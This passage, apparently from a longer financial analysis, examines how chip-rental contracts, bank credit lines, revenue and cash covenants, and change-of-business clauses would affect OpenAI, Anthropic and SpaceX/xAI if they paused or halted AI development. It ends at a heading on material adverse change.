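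If Anthropic gave notice, its fees over the next 90 days would still roughly equal a year of Valor rent. After that, the outcome would depend on whether another company wanted the chips. If xAI halted alone, its competitors would still be short of computing power and might gain Grok's customers as well, so SpaceX could probably replace a tenant. If Anthropic and Google halted too, they would have little reason to keep paying. Anthropic has other computing commitments that run for years, and a contract it can cancel in 90 days would be among the easiest to give up. Even an industry-wide pause on training alone could end the rentals. Both companies wanted the capacity at least partly to serve customers, and they could use their own idle training chips for that instead.

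The timing could be particularly bad in the first half of 2027, when losing Anthropic and Google would leave SpaceX with hundreds of thousands of idle chips and more on the way. Both could stop renting by the end of March if they gave notice at the first opportunity after New Year, and SpaceX expects the first chips under its December lease to arrive in the same half-year.

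## The bank credit lines of OpenAI and Anthropic

Press reports in September 2026 put Anthropic's revolving bank credit line at $15 billion. OpenAI has a revolving line of about $5.2 billion. At last report it had drawn nothing, so if it broke a covenant by halting development, its banks could only refuse to lend. The full line would cover about six weeks of OpenAI's losses at their recent rate.

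### OpenAI's line

OpenAI arranged its credit line in October 2024, the same week it closed a $6.6 billion funding round. OpenAI's *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility* (2024) gives the size as $4 billion and lists nine banks: JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Santander, Wells Fargo, SMBC, UBS and HSBC.

CNBC's *OpenAI gets $4 billion revolving credit line* reports that the line is unsecured and lasts three years, with an option to add $2 billion. OpenAI pays SOFR plus one percentage point on whatever it draws, which came to about 6% at the time. That was a low rate for a company that expected to lose about $5 billion that year. Eight months later, xAI paid 7.25 points over SOFR on its floating-rate loan and had to pledge assets. OpenAI's margin is within the range that SpaceX, a far more established borrower, later paid on its bridge loan.

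The line has grown slowly since then. OpenAI raised it to $4.7 billion in March 2026 and brought in two more banks, according to Yang's (杨) *怕错过OpenAI IPO？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Bank of America added $520 million in July, bringing the total to about $5.2 billion from twelve banks.

Those additions come to $1.22 billion, which fits within the original $2 billion option. Banks that join under such an option usually accept the existing terms. If OpenAI used the option, the line probably still expires in early October 2027, three years after it began. In March, OpenAI could have negotiated a later expiry date, but the reports of the increase don't mention one. A lab that halted in 2027 and counted on this line might find it about to expire.

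OpenAI and the press have disclosed the size, original banks, price, length and lack of collateral of OpenAI's credit line, but not its covenants. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until next year. US companies usually attach their main loan contracts to a public prospectus, so the covenants may become public when OpenAI publishes one.

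OpenAI's losses have grown much faster than its credit line. In 2024, $4 billion would have covered more than nine months of the expected loss. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts the adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, or about $830 million a week. According to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November. That is twice the size of the credit line, but it would last only about a quarter at the third-quarter rate of loss.

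For the banks, however, the risk has fallen compared with what the lab earns. The same is true of Anthropic.

| Lab and date | Credit line | Yearly revenue at about that time | Line as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $4.0 billion | $3.7 billion (forecast for 2024) | 108% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $5.2 billion | $40 billion (four times the quarter's) | 13% |
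| Anthropic, May 2025 | $2.5 billion | $2 billion (annualized) | 125% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | $15 billion | $65 billion (annualized, end of July) | 23% |

A full halt would make this comparison useless to the banks, because there would be no revenue left to repay them from.

### Anthropic's line

Anthropic opened its first credit line in May 2025. Seven banks agreed to lend it up to $2.5 billion over five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025).

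The planned expansion of Anthropic's credit line grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, The Information reported talks over new credit lines worth a few billion dollars. A month later the target was about $10 billion, and Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the final figure was expected to be higher. By September 4 the company was close to agreeing on $15 billion.

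Cailian Press' (财联社) *Anthropic全力冲刺“世纪IPO* (2026) names seventeen banks in the planned group. Morgan Stanley was to lead it, with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citi, Barclays and Wells Fargo in large roles. Bank of America, Deutsche Bank, Royal Bank of Canada and UBS came next, followed by seven others from Canada, France and Japan. Anthropic asked the most active banks for about $1.25 billion each, the next group for about $1 billion, and the rest for $750 million or less. If the first six banks provided $1.25 billion each and the next four $1 billion each, the other seven would need to provide only $500 million each to reach $15 billion.

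Anthropic then filed a credit agreement with its prospectus in October, as one of 33 exhibits that Rijo describes. It is very probably the contract for this credit line. If so, outsiders can check Anthropic's covenants but not OpenAI's. US rules let companies black out immaterial terms that they treat as confidential, and Anthropic blacked out chip prices and some revenue targets in its supplier contracts. But companies rarely black out the covenants in a bank loan. Confirming which tests and conditions apply to Anthropic requires reading the exhibit, but common practice and SpaceX's contracts with several of the same banks suggest the likely ones.

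| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About $5.2 billion (press) | $15 billion (press, before signing) |
| Banks | Twelve | Seventeen |
| Expiry | October 2027 on the 2024 terms | May 2030 for the first line |
| Interest | SOFR plus 1 point on the 2024 terms | A matter for the credit agreement |
| Collateral | None on the 2024 terms | A matter for the credit agreement |
| Covenants | Not disclosed | A matter for the credit agreement |
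| Drawn? | No, as of August | Unclear |

Ortutay reports that Anthropic has $6.2 billion of debt, which the company calls "substantial" in its filings. This is more than its entire first credit line, so some of the money must have come from other lenders or from the larger line. One possible source is the notes that Anthropic issues to Broadcom in place of chip rent.

Either way, Anthropic hardly needs the banks' money at present. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing. The public offering then closed on November 20, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those, so the company raised about $91.5 billion before underwriters' fees. The total is about $222 billion, not counting a private sale of shares at the same time or anything Anthropic has spent since. The credit line is less than 7% of that.

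Anthropic has $895.4 billion of computing commitments, according to a November update to its prospectus that Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Ortutay puts the amount due in the next twelve months at $70 billion. At that rate, the credit line would cover about eleven weeks of payments and the company's cash would cover about three years. Anthropic has to keep paying for computing power even if its customers leave, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

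### How a lab draws on its line, and when banks can refuse

To draw on its revolver, a lab sends a borrowing notice to the lenders' agent. For a loan priced over SOFR, contracts commonly require this notice about three business days ahead. The agent tells each bank how much to send, and the lab receives the total.

With each notice, the lab usually has to confirm that no default exists, that the loan wouldn't cause one, and that its representations are still true in all important respects. Representations are statements a borrower makes about itself in the contract, such as that its accounts are accurate and that it is following the law. If the lab can't truthfully confirm these things, the banks may refuse to lend.

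Many credit contracts have the borrower represent that it has not suffered a material adverse change, meaning a serious worsening of its business or ability to pay. Some require this statement only at signing, which is more common for strong borrowers, while others require it again with every draw. If OpenAI had to repeat the statement with every draw, its banks could argue that a full halt had made the statement false, even if OpenAI had kept every other promise and paid every bill. If the statement was required only at signing, OpenAI could probably still draw the day after it withdrew its models from sale, as long as the halt had not broken a covenant.

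A bank that wrongly refuses a request to draw on a credit line breaches the contract, so banks tend to pay unless they clearly have grounds to refuse. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, many companies drew large sums from their revolving credit lines as a precaution, and the banks generally paid.

Each bank in a shared credit line usually commits to lend only its own share, and the other banks don't have to cover for one that refuses. If one of Anthropic's most active lenders refused to fund its share of a full draw, the company would receive $1.25 billion less, or about 8% of the total.

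#### Drawing before a halt

A lab that plans to halt can avoid much of the risk that its banks will refuse to lend by borrowing before it announces the halt. Suppose OpenAI drew all $5.2 billion a week before it announced a training pause. With SOFR at 4%, it would owe about $260 million of interest a year. If it kept the money in safe short-term investments that earned roughly SOFR, the net cost would be about $52 million a year, which is less than half its average daily loss in the third quarter.

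But if the pause later led to a breach, the banks could demand immediate repayment of the $5.2 billion OpenAI had borrowed. OpenAI could simply repay if it still had the money, but the demand would do it a great deal of harm if it had spent the money on salaries and chip rent.

If a lab hid its plans by giving a false confirmation with its borrowing notice, that would usually be an event of default in itself. Some contracts, mostly for weaker borrowers, also block a draw when the borrower already has more than a set amount of cash. Anthropic, now a public company, would generally have to report a large draw within four business days if it mattered to investors, who might take it as a sign of trouble.

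#### Letters of credit on an undrawn line

A credit line reported as undrawn can also lead to a debt after a halt. Many revolvers, including SpaceX's, let the borrower use part of the line for letters of credit. A lab might give such a letter to the owner of a data center as security for rent. The lab would owe the banks nothing at first, and reports could still fairly call the line undrawn. If the lab then halted and stopped paying rent, the owner could collect from the bank, and the lab would have to reimburse the bank, usually within days.

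It isn't public whether OpenAI uses its $5.2 billion credit line to provide letters of credit to landlords. If $1 billion were committed to such letters, OpenAI could draw only the other $4.2 billion.

#### What the money would buy

The credit lines would run out fastest in a full halt, because the labs would then need the most cash. OpenAI's revenue and loss in the third quarter imply adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter. If a full halt ended its revenue and it did not cut costs, OpenAI would use up the $5.2 billion available from its credit line in a little over three weeks. If it only paused training, and that halved its quarterly loss, the line would last about three months.

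Anthropic's position is much easier. Anthropic gives its third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion, and its operating loss was only $567 million. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, before it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power. It could presumably stop buying much of that computing power soon after a training pause began. The $5 billion may well include the Colossus rental, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice.

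Anthropic would lose more funding from other backers than from its banks if it stopped selling its products. Under the contracts it filed, Google can tie $30 billion of funding, twice the size of the bank line, to revenue targets. A full halt would end that revenue. The target levels are among the terms Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't tell how soon it would miss them.

### What Anthropic has told lenders about a halt

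Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board.

This structure could help Anthropic's directors if shareholders sued them for stopping development. It would help little against the banks, whose rights come from the loan contract. A bank that has lent $1.25 billion can demand it back after an event of default, even if the company halted for a reason that its charter supports.

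The prospectus also warns that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes it as saying this could lead to safety incidents and regulatory intervention. Banks that read the warning know that Anthropic might have to delay or withdraw a model. But they also have reason to fear a long delay. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

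A lab that wants to be able to halt development can ask for terms that allow it in the loan contract. Its banks could agree that a pause in training for safety reasons doesn't count as a material adverse change, or that they will suspend a revenue test for two quarters. The best time to ask is before signing, while banks are still competing to lend. Anthropic was at that stage in the summer of 2026.

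### Why banks lend cheaply to labs that lose money

Part of the explanation is that the banks are repaid before shareholders, whose stakes are worth a large amount. When OpenAI set up its credit line, investors valued the company at $157 billion, about 39 times what the banks had promised to lend. If the lab later ran short of cash, its shareholders would have had good reason to put in more money to protect their stakes, and that money would have repaid the banks. This protection depends on investors still believing in the lab's future, so a halt could remove it just as the lab started to need the banks' money.

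The banks also didn't expect the labs to draw much. A lab that can raise $6.6 billion from investors in one round has little use for a loan it must repay in three years. For most of the term of a line like this, the bank earns a small fee, which would be a poor reason to take the risk. At SpaceX's maximum rate of 0.11%, a bank that committed $1.25 billion to Anthropic would earn less than $1.4 million a year.

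#### Lending to win a place in the IPO

The larger reward comes from other business, especially an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The banks that manage a very large IPO share hundreds of millions of dollars in fees and can expect years of follow-on work, as Reuters noted when Bank of America lent to OpenAI. Outlook Business reports that banks with bigger loan commitments often get more prominent roles in the IPO. Yang adds that no written agreement links the loans to those roles. US law generally bars a bank from making a loan conditional on winning underwriting work, but a borrower is free to favor its lenders.

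Bank of America's change of mind suggests how strong this motive can be. The bank had twice declined to lend to OpenAI, according to Yang, and in March 2026 it still wanted more time to examine the company. Yicai's (第一财经) *美银向OpenAI提供5.2亿美元授信额度 希望在IPO中争取一席之地* (2026) reports that, as recently as 2025, the bank's executives doubted that businesses with such heavy capital spending could last. The bank joined the line within weeks of OpenAI's confidential filing, while seeking roles in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's IPOs. It committed $520 million, more than the average of about $427 million from the eleven banks already in the line.

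OpenAI's revenue was by then far higher than in 2024, so Bank of America may have lent partly because it saw less risk. But a need for cash does not easily explain Anthropic's credit line. The amount under discussion grew from a few billion dollars to $15 billion in about two months, when the company had far more than that in the bank. The line seems to have grown because many banks wanted a place in the IPO and each had to commit money to get one. The four banks that led the line were also the main underwriters of the IPO, according to Cailian Press.

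SpaceX did much the same when it enlarged its revolver a month before its own IPO.

A rough calculation shows how much risk of loss a bank might accept. Suppose an IPO pays $400 million in fees and one of the leading banks earns 15% of them, or $60 million. (Both figures are invented, though the first fits Reuters' description.) That is more than forty years of fees on an undrawn $1.25 billion commitment. If the lab drew the full amount and failed, and the bank recovered half, the bank would lose $625 million. The bank would still expect to come out ahead if it put the chance of that outcome below about one in ten.

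Follow-on work for the banks improves the odds further. On October 26, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion financing for the company with the investment firm Blackstone (Bulusu, 2026, *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic's compute usage*). All three banks were in the planned credit line. Under the deal, Anthropic will lease Broadcom equipment from a special-purpose vehicle, with the first deliveries expected in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic*).

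### How much protection the banks probably negotiated

A bank that earns its money from an IPO has less reason to insist on strict covenants, and it risks losing its role in the offering if it does. Lending in groups strengthens this effect, because the lead banks negotiate the single contract that all the banks normally sign, and they usually have the most to gain from the IPO. A smaller bank without a large role in the IPO might prefer tighter terms, but it can generally only accept the contract or stay out.

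But the motive doesn't remove covenants altogether. SpaceX's banks kept their leverage test when they enlarged its revolver in May 2026, weeks before they shared in what was then the largest IPO ever. Bank of America, Citibank and JPMorgan, which the *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* names among the arrangers of SpaceX's bridge loan, also lend to OpenAI and were in the group for Anthropic. These three banks recently obtained a quarterly test from a borrower they badly wanted as a client.

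SpaceX had positive EBITDA that its lenders could test. OpenAI almost certainly does not, so OpenAI's banks probably either set no quarterly financial test or use one based on revenue or cash. OpenAI would struggle to pass a revenue test for long in a full halt. Whether it passed a cash test would depend on how quickly it cut spending and whether it could still raise money.

Anthropic could accept a test like SpaceX's without much difficulty. If it drew all $15 billion on top of its $6.2 billion of debt, it would owe $21.2 billion. SpaceX's formula subtracts 85% of unrestricted cash from debt, so Anthropic's ratio would stay at or below zero as long as it held at least about $25 billion in cash. With no revenue and $70 billion of spending a year, its cash would take roughly three years to fall to that level. This estimate is too generous if the contract counts Anthropic's chip leases as debt,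 since the new financing alone could add tens of billions of dollars.

A breach would also affect a lab's other relationships with the same banks. At least eight banks are in both OpenAI's line and the planned group for Anthropic: JPMorgan, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, SMBC, UBS and Bank of America. If every large lab halted together, these banks could receive requests to draw on both lines in the same week, and several would also have SpaceX's revolver to consider. The banks could afford the three lines, which total about $25 billion. But they would have to decide whether to trust three borrowers whose prospects had worsened for the same reason, and they would already have arranged much larger sums for the data centers and chips those borrowers rent.

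The prospect of IPO work would influence OpenAI's banks more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's banks have already done the work on its share sale, so they now have only future business to lose by refusing a draw. OpenAI's banks still have an IPO to win, which gives them a strong reason to be accommodating until it happens. A short training pause might not change that. But if OpenAI withdrew its models from sale, it would probably have to postpone the IPO, and its banks would then have little to gain by being accommodating.

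## Revenue and minimum-cash tests for borrowers without profits

A leverage test based on EBITDA gives nonsense results for a company that loses money. A lab that owes $5.2 billion and has EBITDA of minus $10 billion has a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of −0.52. If its losses doubled, the ratio would be −0.26, which is closer to the zero of a company with no debt. If the contract counted any negative ratio as a failure, the lab would fail its first test. According to Sidley's *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026), the ratio also commonly determines changes in the interest margin and how much spare cash the borrower must use for early repayment.

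Lenders to young software companies have long tested revenue and cash instead of profit. *Recurring Revenue Is Not EBITDA*, a guide by the law firm Paul Hastings, explains that such tests let a company reinvest its cash in sales and research before it has to repay debt. *Recurring Revenue Loans* (Fundo, Sheff and Xue, 2023) describes typical borrowers as companies that could generate cash but choose to spend it on growth. The lenders assume that if a borrower stopped spending on growth, most customers would stay and their payments would become profit.

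Anthropic's spending makes it look like such a borrower. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn. But an AI lab may not be able to keep its customers for years with an old product, as a software company often can. A training pause would show whether the lenders' assumption holds for a lab.

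### What lenders test

The most common revenue test caps debt at a multiple of recurring revenue, meaning revenue that lenders expect to continue, such as subscriptions and support fees. Some lenders require a minimum amount of revenue instead of the cap or in addition to it. Fundo and colleagues cite a 2020 loan from HSBC to the software company AvePoint in which the only revenue test was a minimum. A 2021 loan to ZeroFox, a security company, had both a minimum and a cap.

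Lenders usually add a minimum-cash test, because a company can have strong sales and still run out of money. Many contracts test "liquidity", which O'Melveny's *No EBITDA?* (2022) defines as unpledged cash plus any credit the borrower has not yet drawn. Under that definition, a lab can't raise its liquidity by drawing on its credit line, because its undrawn credit falls by the amount its cash rises. In Britain and the rest of Europe, lenders typically check liquidity every month, according to *Recurring revenue based deals* (2022).

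Neither OpenAI nor the press has disclosed a revenue or minimum-cash test in OpenAI's credit line, and SpaceX described none in xAI's old debts. Anthropic's credit agreement, which Rijo lists among the company's public exhibits, would show whether Anthropic has one. OpenAI's line may well have no regular financial test. *Financial Definitions 101* (2024), published by the LSTA, the US loan market's trade association, notes that loans to investment-grade borrowers often have none, or only a loose one. OpenAI's line has the low interest margin and lack of collateral typical of those loans.

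### Typical levels

Most published figures come from loans to much smaller companies, many of them owned by private equity firms. Ropes & Gray's *A Primer on Recurring Revenue Financings* (2020) puts debt at the start of a loan at around 2.25 times recurring revenue. The rating agency KBRA's *Recurring Revenue Loan Metrics Dashboard, Q1 2026* (2026) gives an average of 1.7 times for the 102 borrowers it tracks. Both figures describe what companies owe, so the loans' caps on debt are higher.

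| Term | Typical level | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debt at the start of the loan | About 2.25 times recurring revenue | Ropes & Gray |
| Average debt, March 2026 | 1.7 times recurring revenue | KBRA |
| Margin for error above the borrower's forecast | 15% to 25%, or 15% to 35% | Ropes & Gray; O’Melveny |
| Average cash held, March 2026 | About 19% of yearly recurring revenue | Calculated from KBRA |
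| Switch to an EBITDA test | After one to three years, or two to four | Ropes & Gray; Fundo and colleagues |

Lenders set the cap by adding a margin for error to the debt-to-revenue ratio in the borrower's own forecast. This can make the test much stricter than it looks for a fast-growing company. Suppose a lab forecasts that its revenue will double in a year while its debt stays the same, and the lender sets the cap 25% above the forecast ratio. The lab would then need revenue growth of at least 60% to pass. If a training pause merely kept revenue flat, the lab would fail the test.

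A revenue minimum fixed in dollars has the opposite weakness, because it becomes easier to meet as the borrower grows. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked figures in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026). If a company growing this fast had a minimum set at 80% of its first year's revenue, it could lose 77% of its second year's revenue before falling below that minimum.

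These conventions may not carry over to a frontier lab. The largest recurring-revenue loans that Fundo and colleagues mention were between $3 billion and $5 billion, so OpenAI's credit line would have exceeded them all. Lenders have also become warier of such loans, partly because they fear that AI will take customers from software companies. KBRA observed an AI-related slowdown in new lending. Development Corporate's *SaaS Private Credit Lenders Are Done With ARR*, an adviser's blog post, reports that none of the eight software loans placed by the investment bank Lincoln International in early 2026 relied on recurring revenue, though this is a small sample from one bank.

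### How long a revenue cap takes to bind

Consider a hypothetical lab with $50 billion of annualized revenue that has drawn the whole of a $5.2 billion credit line. Its contract caps debt at one times revenue. (The size matches OpenAI's line, but the cap and the drawing are invented.) The lab pauses training, and its revenue then falls by 5% a month as customers leave. The number of months until its debt reaches the cap is

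n = ln(D ÷ (c × R)) ÷ ln(1 − d)

where D is the debt, c the cap, R the starting revenue and d the monthly fall. Here that is ln(0.104) ÷ ln(0.95), or about 44 months.

The cap takes so long to bind because the debt is only about a tenth of revenue, so revenue would have to fall by almost 90% before the lab reached it. A more typical borrower, with debt of 1.7 times revenue and a cap 20% above that, would reach the cap after a 17% fall in revenue, which would take less than four months at 5% a month.

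The definition of recurring revenue could also shorten the 44 months. O'Melveny reports that lenders count only fixed payments over a set term, usually at least 12 months. But AI labs earn much of their revenue from customers who pay for what they use. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying this way, according to Kahn. If only a fifth of the hypothetical lab's revenue qualified, the lab would reach the cap in about 13 months. Other contracts define recurring revenue more broadly. A 2021 loan to Par Technology, cited by Fundo and colleagues, counted transaction fees and did not require a contract with the customer.

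In a full halt, how soon the lab would fail the test depends on the period measured. Many contracts multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve or the latest quarter's by four. The lab would fail the monthly version at the end of its first full month without sales and the quarterly version at the end of its first full quarter. Some contracts instead add up the past four quarters. After nine months without sales, that total would still include one quarter's revenue of $12.5 billion, more than twice the debt, so the lab would not fail until a full year after it stopped selling.

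### Which test the lab would fail first

Suppose the same lab has $25 billion in cash and must keep at least $5 billion. Its revenue is about $4.2 billion a month, and it spends $7 billion a month, including $2.5 billion on training. If it kept training and its revenue stayed flat, it would fail the cash test in the eighth month. A pause would cut its spending to $4.5 billion a month, so its cash would fall more slowly at first, but the monthly shortfall would grow as customers left.

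The table shows the first month-end at which the lab would fail each test. It adds a minimum-revenue test set at $40 billion a year, 80% of the starting level. For simplicity, it calculates annual revenue as the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve and keeps spending at $4.5 billion throughout, even in the full halt, when the lab would save the cost of serving customers.

| Monthly fall in revenue | Debt above one times revenue | Revenue below $40 billion | Cash below $5 billion |
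|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Month 113 | Month 12 | Month 19 |
| 5% | Month 45 | Month 5 | Month 14 |
| 10% | Month 22 | Month 3 | Month 10 |
| 20% | Month 11 | Month 2 | Month 8 |
| Full halt | Month 1 | Month 1 | Month 5 |

In every pause, the lab would fail the minimum-revenue test first, while it still had most of its cash. If revenue fell 5% a month, it would have about $20 billion left, nearly four times what it owed, so it could repay the whole loan and end the test. The minimum-cash test is more dangerous because the lab would fail it only when it had little left to repay with.

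The debt cap would bind last in these pauses. It would bind before the cash test only if revenue fell by more than about 30% a month.

The table assumes that the lab can stop paying for training, but long commitments to rent chips may prevent this. If the hypothetical lab still had to spend $7 billion a month and lost 5% of its revenue each month, it would fail the cash test in month six, two months sooner than if it had kept training and held its revenue steady. The pause would have to save about $1.2 billion a month, roughly half the training budget, for the lab to pass its month-eight test.

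A lab with an undrawn credit line and no other debt that counted toward the debt cap could not exceed the cap, but it could still fail the other two tests and lose access to the line. Some contracts avoid this by applying a test only once the borrower has drawn more than a set amount.

Other lenders reduce the credit line itself as customers leave. Fundo and colleagues describe revolving credit lines whose limit depends on revenue and on churn, the rate at which the borrower loses recurring revenue. Suppose the limit were two months' revenue multiplied by the share of revenue the lab would keep over a year at its latest monthly rate of loss. With no churn, the hypothetical lab could borrow $8.3 billion. One month into the pause, its monthly revenue would be down 5%. At that rate, it would keep 54% of its revenue over a year, so the limit would drop to about $4.3 billion. That is less than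 the lab had already drawn, and contracts usually require the borrower to repay the excess.

#### Shareholders' money as a remedy

Many of these loans include an equity cure, which lets shareholders fix a failed test by putting in money. Ropes & Gray explain that for a revenue test, the money generally has to repay part of the loan and doesn't count as revenue. At month 48, the hypothetical lab would have annualized revenue of about $4.3 billion, so its shareholders could bring the debt back within the cap by repaying about $0.9 billion. In a full halt, with no revenue left, they would have to repay all $5.2 billion.

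Cures for the cash test are less common. Ropes & Gray report that lenders generally don't allow them, while O'Melveny found that some do. The difference matters only after a borrower fails the test, because shareholders can always add cash before the test date. A lab planning to halt would therefore want to receive any new money from shareholders before it halts.

### The switch to an EBITDA test

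Loan contracts with a revenue test almost always replace it with an EBITDA test after a fairly short period, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2022). By then, lenders expect the company to be making money. KBRA counted four borrowers that switched in the first quarter of 2026, the same number as in the previous quarter.

For a lab that had paused training, this date could matter more than the debt cap. Suppose the hypothetical lab's contract required the switch two years after the pause began. If revenue fell 5% a month, the lab would by then be taking in $14.6 billion a year and spending $54 billion. Even if it had raised enough money to pass the cash test, it would fail any ordinary leverage test, about 20 months before its debt reached the cap.

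Borrowers that pass an EBITDA test can often switch to earnings-based tests early and then pay lower interest. A lab whose pause made it profitable might find this attractive, but it would then rely on its earnings to pass just as customers began to leave.

Some smaller loans never switch from revenue tests to profit tests. Lenders call them "ARR for life", after annual recurring revenue, and Fundo and colleagues cite loans to the software companies Procore and Alkami as examples. A lab that wanted to be able to pause development would probably find such a loan easier to keep, as long as its revenue held up.

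### How quickly customers could leave

The 5% monthly fall is an assumption, and a lab's contracts would do little to prevent a faster one. Anthropic's customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Some have agreed to fixed minimum payments over several years in return for lower prices. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, or about four months of revenue at its average rate for the first half of the year.

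Software companies have usually lost customers more slowly than a paused lab might. KBRA's *Structured Credit Trend Watch* expects any damage from AI to software borrowers to emerge over several renewal cycles, as customers decide whether to sign again. A business that pays an AI lab by usage can switch to a rival's model without waiting for a renewal date. It would still have to test the new model and adapt its own software, which may keep many customers from leaving in the first months of a pause.

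If every lab paused together, the 2% row in the table might be more realistic. Even then, the hypothetical lab would fail the minimum-revenue test after a year and the cash test seven months later.

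## Clauses on change of business, material adverse change and cross-default

A lab can default on a loan even if it makes every payment on time. SpaceX promised its banks not to permanently close a large part of its business, and breaking that promise is an event of default, with no time allowed to fix the breach. Pausing training would not break the promise, but permanently closing the AI business probably would, because that business brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

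### Changing or closing the business

Lenders judge a borrower by its existing business, so most loan contracts bar it from moving into a very different one. The usual wording allows new lines of business only if they are related to the existing ones. Such a clause would prevent a software company from opening a casino but not from dropping a product.

The *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* goes further. SpaceX and its subsidiaries promised not to "fundamentally and substantively alter the character of their business, taken as a whole" from what it was on March 2, 2026. Leaving a business can alter a company's character as much as entering one, but the change has to be fundamental, and the banks would have to judge it across rockets, satellites, X and AI together. The clause also allows extensions of the business and related activities, which almost certainly include renting out chips. The March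 agreement already mentions customers who use or lease SpaceX's data centers, although SpaceX didn't sign its contract with Anthropic until May. If xAI stopped training and rented its chips to other labs, SpaceX would keep this promise.

SpaceX has almost certainly repaid the bridge loan, so the clause now matters mainly in the revolver. The *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver*, which sets out the revolver's terms as of March, has the same wording, and the increase in May apparently did not change it. But the revolver measures change from its own closing date, almost certainly February 7, 2025, a year before SpaceX bought xAI. Shutting down xAI could hardly breach the clause, because it would make SpaceX more like the company it was on that date.

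In both contracts, SpaceX also promises not to "permanently suspend or cease operating a substantial portion of the business", and this promise is more dangerous for a lab that halts. It isn't tied to a past date, so it covers the AI business as it stands now. The bridge agreement doesn't define "a substantial portion", but its limits on sales treat a business as material once it earns more than 10% of revenue, and a court might look to that figure.

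SpaceX's revenue was $7.81 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026), and $14.58 billion in the third. The table compares these totals with the AI figures for the same period.

| What SpaceX stops for good | Share of revenue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | None directly | No breach |
| Selling Grok | Less than 5% | No breach |
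| Renting chips to Anthropic | About 26% in the third quarter | Possible breach |
| The whole AI segment, including X | 52% in the third quarter | Probable breach |

The AI segment's share was only about a third in the second quarter. As the segment grows, the case that closing it would be a breach becomes stronger.

Much depends on the word "permanently". A halt with an end date, or with stated conditions for restarting, is a temporary suspension. An open-ended halt is harder to classify. If SpaceX dismissed its AI researchers, sold its chips and gave up its power contracts, the banks could cite those steps as proof that it didn't intend to resume. Keeping the staff and equipment would be the best evidence that the halt was temporary, but it would cost money that the halt was supposed to save.

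Who ended the chip rentals would also matter, since either side can give notice. If Anthropic left and SpaceX looked for another customer, SpaceX would still be in the rental business. If SpaceX gave notice because it wanted the chips to stop running, the banks could treat that as closing part of its business.

Mothballing a site raises a smaller problem. SpaceX promised in the bridge agreement to keep its important properties in good repair and working order, but it could have switched off a data center without breaking this promise as long as it maintained the site. Neglect would have been a breach only if it could be expected to have a "Material Adverse Effect", which the agreement defines narrowly, and SpaceX would have had thirty days after written notice to fix it.

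A halt is more likely to put a company that sells only AI in breach. Several of SpaceX's banks also lend to OpenAI or planned to lend to Anthropic, so those labs' loan contracts may contain similar wording. If they do, a full halt of six months would probably not be a breach, but a permanent one would be, because selling access to models is nearly all these companies do. European loans can be stricter. The Loan Market Association, a London trade body, publishes a standard contract for leveraged loans that makes it a default to suspend, or threaten to suspend, a material part of the business. Under that clause, a lab that sold only AI would default on the first day of a full halt, and perhaps on the day it announced one.

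### Selling or sharing what a halt leaves idle

A lab that halts may want to sell its chips or let someone else study its models, and SpaceX's contracts restrict both. SpaceX may not dispose of a business that earned more than 10% of its revenue over the past four quarters, or of any assets relating to that business. Read literally, this would stop it from selling even one idle AI chip without its banks' consent. Loan contracts usually exempt surplus equipment, and SpaceX's probably do too. SpaceX's contracts also expressly let it sell chips as part of a financing, for example by selling them at a fair price and renting them back. But that is a way of borrowing against the chips, and SpaceX would then owe rent on equipment it wasn't using.

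The same restriction covers licenses of intellectual property, including non-exclusive ones. If xAI stopped development and wanted a government laboratory or a joint safety institute to examine Grok's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the banks might have to approve any license this involved. The wording would also cover many ordinary licenses to customers, which the banks can hardly have intended, so a court might read it more narrowly.

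### Material adverse change

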